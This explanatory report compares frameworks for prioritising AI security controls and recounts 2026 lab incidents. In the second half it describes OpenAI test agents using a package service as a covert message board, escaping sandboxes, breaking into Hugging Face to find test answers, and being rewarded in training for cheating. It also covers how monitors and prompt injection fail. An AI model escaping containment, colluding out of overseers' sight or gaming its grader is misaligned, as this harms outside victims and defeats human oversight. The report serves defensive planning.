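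The table is based on research literature rather than counts of incidents, and Natanzi and Tang say a team should adjust the priorities to its own field. In finance, they would separate giving advice from the authority to make transactions. The refund agent's model could then recommend a refund, and a separate program with its own rules would decide whether to pay it. In healthcare, they want professionals to oversee important recommendations and outputs to show their sources, which is more useful advice for the hospital's drafting assistant than any row of the table.

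### Refusing tool calls by default

In September 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing, published guidance for companies that run or are building agents. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote the guidance with three AWS security specialists, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They describe a four-stage progression. Prompt injection is already a problem in the simplest deployments, before an agent has any tools.

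They consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical measure for agents. Progent works this way, blocking any call that no rule allows. A list of banned actions lets through any harmful action the team didn't think of, while refusal by default blocks everything the team forgot, including legitimate actions. If nobody wrote a rule for refunding postage, a customer has to wait for her postage refund, but that is usually less harmful than an unlimited refund.

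For monitoring, Rittenhouse and Johnson would start with the highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. They don't think a team can reuse alerts designed for human users, because an AI coding tool that starts many programs at once looks suspicious even when it is working properly. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are already running during those 30 days. Refusal by default protects the company in the meantime, so the guidance implies that rules for tool calls come first, then data collection, then tuned alerts.

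Rittenhouse and Johnson also propose a measure called attack surface minutes, which is how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. A company can use it to decide when it needs continuous monitoring instead of a weekly scan. They want software to suspend any agent that crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The software should then revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, disable its tools and restrict its data.

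AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. Rittenhouse oversees three of its security products, and AWS developed Cedar, one of the two policy tools named in the guidance. But the other tool, Open Policy Agent, comes from outside AWS, and a team can follow the main recommendation without buying anything, since a few lines of code in front of the refund agent's three tools would be enough.

### Singapore's three levels of control

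*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which sorts controls into three levels. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

- Level 0 controls are compulsory, and a team must adopt them as written.
- Level 1 controls are standard, and a team may adapt them.
- Level 2 controls are best practice, recommended for high-risk systems.

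The controls a system needs depend on what it can do, such as running code, searching the web or making payments. A team lists these capabilities, looks up the risks that come with each one, and scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It drops any risk that scores below a minimum on either scale, then applies the controls listed for the remaining risks.

In one invented example, an agent searches the web and writes research reports. Its company starts with 38 possible risks and keeps those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. A second agent builds simple web applications and puts them on a test server. Its company starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because it is more cautious and sets the likelihood threshold at 3.

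The refund agent would have more risks than the other two running examples because it makes payments, changes records and sends customers messages in the company's name. The account assistant reads records and answers questions. The drafting assistant would get little beyond the minimum that applies to every system.

Requiring a minimum score on both scales can exclude a severe risk because it seems unlikely. If a leak of the account assistant's whole customer database scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, both invented companies would drop it, yet they would keep a nuisance that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A Level 0 control might cover the leak anyway, but it would be safer to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

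Khoo and colleagues suggest that the starting list include only risks supported by academic research or a real case. They leave it to future research to test whether the controls work.

### RAND and the six cyber agencies

RAND's list orders controls by how much risk each could remove, which can produce a different order from ranking them by value for money. In the refund agent example, which uses invented losses, access limits remove $810,000 of expected loss and an approval gate removes $550,000, so access limits come first. If the controls are ranked by loss removed per week of build time, the gate comes first, because it takes three weeks to build and access limits take five.

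In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend deciding whether a task suits an agent at all before turning to controls. They limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out the refund agent. The limit would also rule out the account assistant if it counts as an agent, because its data is sensitive.

| Guidance | Drafting assistant | Account assistant | Refund agent |
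|---|---|---|---|
| Natanzi and Tang | No matching row | Access control before each lookup, then labels and logs | Narrow tools, human confirmation and logs |
| SANS and AWS | Filter private data out of the drafts | Limit each lookup to what the customer may see | Refuse unlisted calls, send high-impact ones to a person, and monitor this system first |
| Khoo and colleagues | The minimum for every system | The minimum, plus controls for handling customer data | The same, plus controls for payments and official messages |
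| RAND's criterion, applied to the invented losses | Output checks | Access limits | Access limits |
| Six cyber agencies | Not an agent, so outside the advice | Too sensitive for an agent | Too risky for an agent |

### Where the recommendations agree and conflict

The authors largely agree about the account assistant. Those who deal with private records want to apply the user's permissions before anything reaches the model. They also agree that written instructions to the model can't replace this limit. Rittenhouse and Johnson say people can bypass prompts, and Natanzi and Tang would not use prompts as the main protection for any system with private data or tools.

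The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors drew on some of the same sources. Natanzi and Tang checked their categories against an earlier list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and Khoo and colleagues compare their framework with OWASP's work on agents. Most of the authors also work on security, which may explain why they say so little about answers that are simply wrong. None of them includes checking answers against the document among the first controls for a document assistant. If a team used those same controls for the account assistant, it would keep one customer's records from another, but the assistant could still give a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a charge.

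The six agencies recommend deploying AI on low-risk tasks first, while Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend monitoring the highest-risk running agents first. This seems to be the clearest conflict between the recommended orders, but a company can follow both. It can choose a low-risk first project and, if it already has a refund agent, monitor that before anything else.

The recommendations on prompt injection are harder to reconcile. For an agent that reads websites, Khoo and colleagues suggest a detector for planted instructions, a filter on web content, and a structured search service instead of copying whole pages. All three make a successful attack less likely, while Rittenhouse and Johnson put more emphasis on limiting what a successful attack can do. Khoo and colleagues' choice is reasonable for an agent that can only search the web and write a report, but it would be a poor first choice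 for the refund agent, because a detector that misses one malicious email in ten still lets some attackers reach the payment tool.

They also differ on how much a team can leave out. Under the Singapore framework, a company with a high tolerance for risk can raise its thresholds until only a few risks remain. Rittenhouse and Johnson allow less discretion. They want a person to check every high-impact action, regardless of the system's confidence. That rule works only if the company defines "high-impact" narrowly enough for the clerk to read each request properly.

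### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its top-ten lists of software weaknesses. Its August 2026 list for applications built on language models is the first to use records of real incidents as well as expert opinion. OWASP (2026) says it tested practitioners' judgement against thousands of incidents.

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers then found 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type. The project gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Its leaders wanted the data to change a risk's rank when opinion and evidence were far apart, without letting one unusual year overturn the experts' view.

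The weights can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose voters give prompt injection 100 points and misinformation 40, while the two score 0 and 100 on the incident record. Prompt injection ranks higher with OWASP's weights, by 75 to 55, but misinformation ranks higher with equal weights, by 70 to 50.

The scores are invented, but opinion and evidence do differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not be in the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or software rely on, was among the most frequent problems in the record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project leaders as saying that they learned more from such disagreements than from the agreements.

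OWASP explains the low count for prompt injection by saying that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overestimate the threat, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The record may also omit the cause of an incident. If a planted instruction made an assistant reveal a customer's address and the company kept no copy of the instruction, someone would probably record only a disclosure.

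SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full final order, which differs a good deal from the 2025 list.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
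| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. It rose partly because companies now use more agents. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but agents had become the norm by 2026. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says in OWASP's announcement that expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly on this risk. If he is right, excessive agency would have ranked high under almost any weighting of the two.

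Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, for example when a website runs the model's text as code. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created one of OWASP's tools, told ReversingLabs that it fell in OWASP's ranking because the other risks became more urgent, not because it became safer. He also said the category had grown to include output that makes a program fetch a link automatically.

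Patel's explanation may be incomplete. All five risks that ranked below output handling in 2025 now rank above it. Two of them, excessive agency and unbounded consumption, have become more pressing as agents spread. It is less clear why hidden context exposure and embedding weaknesses also overtook it, since each fell a place. The voters may have become less worried about output handling, or the classifiers may have found few incidents of it.

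### Why a list of risks doesn't give an order of work

Output checks do more than OWASP's category covers, so the 2026 list is not a reason to leave them until last. A grounding check on the account assistant's answers deals with misinformation, which rose two places. A rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price limits the damage from excessive agency and prompt injection, so the same few lines of code can reduce the first, third and tenth risks on the list.

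The order also depends on how much work each safeguard takes. Unbounded consumption, ranked sixth, means that an attacker or a fault makes the system use far too much computing. One request to an agent can start hundreds of operations, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs. A limit of 20 tool calls per email would stop most of this, and an engineer could add it in an hour. Prompt injection ranks first, but nobody knows how to eliminate it. It makes sense to add the limit before starting two months' work on prompt injection.

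OWASP's recommendation covers what teams should work on, not how safeguards should be ranked. Its project leaders advise teams to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone does fool it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, applies this reasoning to budgets and would spend less on protecting the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

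Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, worries that the industry will respond by adding more gates and approvals. An agent behaves slightly differently on every run, so he doubts that anyone can approve its behaviour in advance. He would put feedback first, with quick detection of failures and automatic changes to prevent them from happening again. He also argues that restricting agents too much would stop them from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

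His approach suits small, frequent mistakes, such as refunding postage that the company doesn't owe. It is a poor fit for the account assistant, because learning from a leak doesn't help the customer whose address has already leaked. Access limits, such as a cap on what the agent's credential can refund, can also be set without predicting behaviour.

### NIST's attempt at a general order

NIST has tried to set priorities for organisations of every kind. Its Cyber AI Profile applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The framework is a long list of outcomes, such as managing credentials and keeping logs. The profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 proposed a priority for each outcome in each area.

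| Level | Name | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Address it immediately, as far as resources allow |
| 2 | Moderate | Address it after the high priorities |
| 3 | Foundational | Address it with less urgency, though it is still important |

Readers sent more than 1,400 comments on the draft as a whole. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that many found the priorities unclear and asked for different names, better definitions, an extra level and an explanation of how NIST had assigned the numbers. Some wanted to know what to do when one outcome had different priorities in different areas. "Foundational" was an especially confusing name for the lowest level, since a foundation is usually built first.

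In April 2026, NIST offered four options for its priorities. It preferred to remove them and keep the explanations beside each outcome. The other options were to keep three levels and define them better, add a fourth level for work that other work depends on, or replace the priorities with a scale showing how much AI changes each task.

NIST's main reason against setting priorities is that the profile's readers are too varied. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and answer to different regulators. The three running examples have the same problem on a smaller scale, because giving approval gates high priority would suit the refund agent but waste the drafting assistant's budget. NIST also expects priorities to go out of date quickly, and it worries that some organisations will use a second profile with a conflicting order. Two of its earlier profiles for particular technologies,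 on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, do not set priorities.

Another of NIST's reasons is that a security manager may struggle to get money for an outcome to which NIST gives its lowest priority, even when it is the most important one for her company. This could easily happen to the account assistant's team, because a finance director who sees a "3" beside the limit on lookups has an official reason to postpone that limit.

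The same argument can support keeping the priorities. A manager whose company would rather spend nothing can cite a "1" from NIST to argue for spending, and she loses that help if the numbers are removed. The draft also let organisations raise or lower any priority to suit their circumstances, which answers part of the objection about different readers. The people who most need an order are also the least able to work one out. A hospital with a security department can read the explanations and decide for itself. Three engineers with a launch date may treat the order of the list as a ranking, though nobody chose it as one, and stop when they run out of time.

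In most of the complaints NIST reports, commenters asked for improvements such as clearer definitions and a fourth level, so they presumably want to use the priorities. NIST's proposal would end the confusion but wouldn't make those improvements.

A compromise might keep only the level for prerequisites. Which safeguard matters most depends on the system, but the dependencies between safeguards vary much less. For example, an alert needs a log whether the system is used in a shop or a hospital. One comment on a different part of the draft made a similar suggestion, proposing minimum standards for a few things, including the records an AI system keeps, the privileges an agent has, and tests that recovery works.

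NIST discussed the options with the public on 28 April and invited written comments until 15 May, to help it prepare the next draft.

### Two precedents

NIST has dropped a set of priorities before, from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. The 2013 edition gave controls priority codes and recommended building the P1 controls first, then P2, then P3. One purpose of the codes was to ensure that agencies built a control before others that relied on it. For example, choosing which events to log was P1, and deciding how long to keep the logs was P3.

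The 2020 edition has no such codes, but NIST kept three sets of controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency rates the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, then starts from the set that matches the highest rating. NIST therefore still recommends how much work a system needs based on its stakes, but no longer recommends which controls to put in place first.

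The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, still recommends safeguards in a staged order. Version 8.1 of its CIS Controls contains 153 safeguards in three implementation groups. The first group has 56 safeguards for organisations with little security expertise. The second adds 74 for those with staff who manage IT and security, and the third adds 23 for those that employ security specialists. Every organisation starts with the first group.

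The CIS order for logging is close to what would suit the refund agent. CIS puts collecting logs in its first group, and storing them centrally and reviewing them regularly in its second. A small company can therefore start collecting logs early without committing to review them all.

CIS can give one order to very different organisations because it asks about their means, such as whether they have a security specialist, and the answers don't depend on the details of a system. But means and stakes don't always match. A company with three engineers is in the first group because of its small staff, and CIS assumes that such a company mostly holds data of low sensitivity. If the company runs the account assistant, however, it holds everyone's private records. Its limited means don't make a disclosure less harmful, so they are a reason to choose a less ambitious system.

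The CIS safeguards are also for computer systems in general. They would help protect the server and passwords, but a team would have to add its own checks on answers and rules for tool calls.

### How little anyone has measured

Nobody has shown that companies following one of these orders have fewer incidents than companies following another. In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said there was no large, long-term comparison of incident rates under different frameworks.

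OWASP's records are newer and much larger than anything behind the earlier lists, but they can't fill this gap. They count incidents by type, so they can't show which safeguards a company had built. They also don't count systems that ran without trouble. If excessive agency causes twice as many incidents as it did a year ago while companies run four times as many agents, incidents per agent have halved, even though the risk rises on the list. A vulnerability database also mostly records flaws that somebody found, whether or not they harmed anyone.

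Help Net Security cites an IBM figure that comes closer to measuring results. Organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per data breach in 2025. But a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may be careless about security in other ways too, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the difference AI governance would have prevented. It also gives no basis for choosing which safeguard to build first.

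A proper comparison of different orders would need many systems. Suppose 2% of deployments have a serious incident each year, and a better order of work would halve that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 deployments in each of two groups for a year. If serious incidents were ten times as common, about 200 in each group would be enough.

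Even then, companies with better monitoring would notice more incidents and might appear to do worse. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only events that outsiders would notice, such as refunds that customers dispute, or by planting the same test failures in every system. They would also need to assign the orders at random, because a company that chooses to build access limits first may be more careful in general. Few companies would let a researcher decide which safeguards to postpone. Some might agree to vary the order among low-stakes systems like the drafting assistant, but the results would be less useful for the refund agent.

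## What did AI labs put first after the incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, agents that several AI labs were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and the labs had to choose which safeguards to put first. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that reported such break-ins. Nobody has measured which order works best, but the labs' choices are useful evidence for other teams. That evidence has limits, because a lab ranks its safeguards partly by what its models can do, while a deployer mostly cares about one use.

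### Safeguards triggered by what a model can do

A lab can't know every way customers will use a model, so it tests what the model can do, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, and adds safeguards when the results cross a threshold.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity in September 2026. Anthropic has used similar thresholds, though it has since rewritten its policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against weapons misuse and model theft because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of these thresholds.

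Ranking safeguards by these thresholds can give a different order from the one a deployer would choose. A company might run its refund agent on a small, weak model far below the High threshold. The agent could still send $900 to a stranger, because the harm depends on what the payment software will accept, and a weak model may be easier to fool. Another company might use a Critical model only to draft internal memos. The stakes of that deployment are low, but the lab still has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could use them for purposes other than memos.

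The scale of harm also differs. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The account assistant could show every customer's records to strangers and still fall far below that threshold, so its team would never limit lookups if they waited to reach it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install programs from an internal package service, so they didn't need outside access. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately. To measure the models' full abilities, it had left out many of the safeguards it uses with customers.

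The weak point was the package service, which could reach the internet itself and let agents leave files on it. The agents used it as a message board, then exploited previously unknown flaws to get out through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. Most of them already had the correct answer by then, but carried on because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

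OpenAI's technical report shows that people at the company had several chances to stop this.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
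| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The June alert had come two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Responders to that alert had already found the activity and its source, so they needed a rule for what to do about it, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

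There is little independent evidence about why the warnings failed, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages about the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision in June and the response on 19 July.

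### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

| Date | Lab | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Stops the tests and cuts outgoing network access from the research sandboxes |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | Shuts down the main research model and its relatives, and locks away the weights |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Publishes its new security, monitoring, training and incident-response plans |
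| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Says it has halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments |

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. OpenAI had a particular reason to pause this training, which had encouraged agents to cheat and to break into parts of the training system. When the company reviewed the main model's training, it found that some agents had received good scores for doing so.

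OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but they found and stopped another copy six days later.

OpenAI based its new security rules on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. Risky code must run in an isolated virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and a separate set around the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to regularly attack these barriers, since a harmless-looking change can open a gap.

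OpenAI monitors agents by having a second model read their actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. It now requires this for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. These are capability thresholds, so the amount of monitoring rises with the model's ability, whatever the task.

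The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the on-call staff let the test continue although they knew its agents had caused the alert.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for its models, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. These would cover alignment training (teaching a model to do what its developers intend), containment and monitoring.

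Anthropic's pauses lasted several weeks, and the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is a large shift, but reliability includes keeping the service available, so the number doesn't show how many of them worked on preventing another break-in.

### What the October practices ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices in response to the same summer's incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. That description fits OpenAI's July tests well, but not the refund agent.

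Much of the advice concerns the time before a run starts. The agencies want an operator to:

- apply least privilege, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway
- tell the agent what the task covers and what is out of bounds
- build a quick way to stop it, and decide in advance which events call for that
- have people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them
- hold drills, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report harm

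They tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator should also carry out a structured risk assessment and start testing only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. National Law Review explains that one assessment can cover several runs, so the leaders don't have to meet before every test.

The agencies sort the ten practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, which is roughly the order in which an incident unfolds, and they want organisations to keep using all of them. They don't rank the practices, though they call preparation the foundation of incident management. They also say that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, but they leave severity scores to future work. A small team therefore gets little help deciding which practices can wait.

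Some of the advice tells operators to test controls before using them and, after an incident, to check the repairs before restarting. National Law Review describes one such check, in which the operator replays the agent's earlier actions to see whether the stronger controls would have caught them.

The agencies and the labs differ in how far they trust AI to monitor AI. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems for this. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that labs rely almost entirely on them during tests, because people can't read that much data. OpenAI partly addresses the problem by having a model read everything and people respond to the worst alerts. Those people still depend on the model to raise the alert, so the network limits need to work without the model.

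In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in taking the victims' side. The agencies ask labs to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI could notify it, so potential victims still need their own monitoring.

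### Why the labs' order is weak evidence

The labs did most of this work at once, so we can't learn much from their lists about which safeguard they value most. OpenAI announced plans for security, monitoring, training and incident response on the same day. A company that can reassign 150 engineers has less need to choose between safeguards than a team of three.

The order in which OpenAI acted doesn't show which safeguards it considered most important. It stopped the tests and cut off network access first, but those were also the quickest steps. OpenAI can block a connection in an hour, while teaching a model to give up on impossible tasks takes much longer. The early steps may have been the most valuable, but OpenAI would probably have started with them even if they weren't.

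The kind of incident also influenced the response. The labs worked on sandboxes because agents had escaped from them. If the summer's scandal had been a chatbot that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose, the labs would presumably have given output checks a much higher priority. The known incidents may not be typical even of escapes. Johnson reports that many researchers at the labs think hundreds or even thousands more may have happened over the summer, and OpenAI found its agent's June intrusion into the Medicare portal only by going back through old runs.

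The Hugging Face agents ran without OpenAI's usual customer safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. In these preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The break-in is therefore not good evidence that the same model would attack outside systems when a customer uses it.

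These comparisons aren't good evidence that customers are safe, either, because OpenAI ran them on its own products after the fact. Its claim that today's monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in is similarly weak, because its investigators had improved their monitors with hindsight. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough. If 100 out of 1,000 agents would have attacked an outside system, one still would after the reduction, and it could pass its discovery to the rest on a shared message board.

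### What an ordinary deployer can copy

A company that rents a model can't retrain it, has no weights to guard, and may not be able to see its full chain of thought. It therefore can't use much of the labs' work, but it can use several parts that take fewer resources.

The most direct lesson is that a test system should lose access to real customers and money before anyone removes its checks. The refund agent's team might switch off the output checks while testing a new model, because the checks get in the way, but leave a working payment credential in the test copy. That would repeat OpenAI's mistake on a small scale. The team should first give the test copy invented customers and a payment program that moves no money.

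A team should also look at what the agent's supporting services can reach. OpenAI blocked its agents from the internet but let them use a service that had internet access. Similarly, a firewall might stop the refund agent from contacting unknown websites, but the agent could still reach them through its ticketing system if that system opens any link in a ticket. An engineer can find such routes by listing every service the agent uses and checking what each one can contact.

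Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. The refund agent's team can similarly let the agent pass a case to a clerk without counting that as a failure. If the team tells the agent to resolve every email, it has a reason to guess when an order is missing from the database.

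OpenAI's 30-minute rule is too slow for the refund agent, so the payment software should pause immediately after a severe alert until a person restarts it. At the usual rate of $1,000 an hour, a false alarm that takes 30 minutes to clear delays about $500 of refunds. Pausing the account assistant leaves customers without answers, so its team needs clerks or a phone line ready to take over.

The replay check is also easy to adopt. If an instruction planted in an email produced a $900 refund, the team can send that email and several rewordings of it through the repaired test system before turning payments back on.

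Finally, a deployer depends on its vendor to report problems. Executive Gov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. The refund agent's company could ask its provider to notify it within a fixed number of days of finding that a model has bypassed its limits, even if only in testing. A small customer may not get that promise from a large lab, but it can still follow the lab's public incident reports and, when one concerns the model it uses, check whether its own limits would have prevented the incident.
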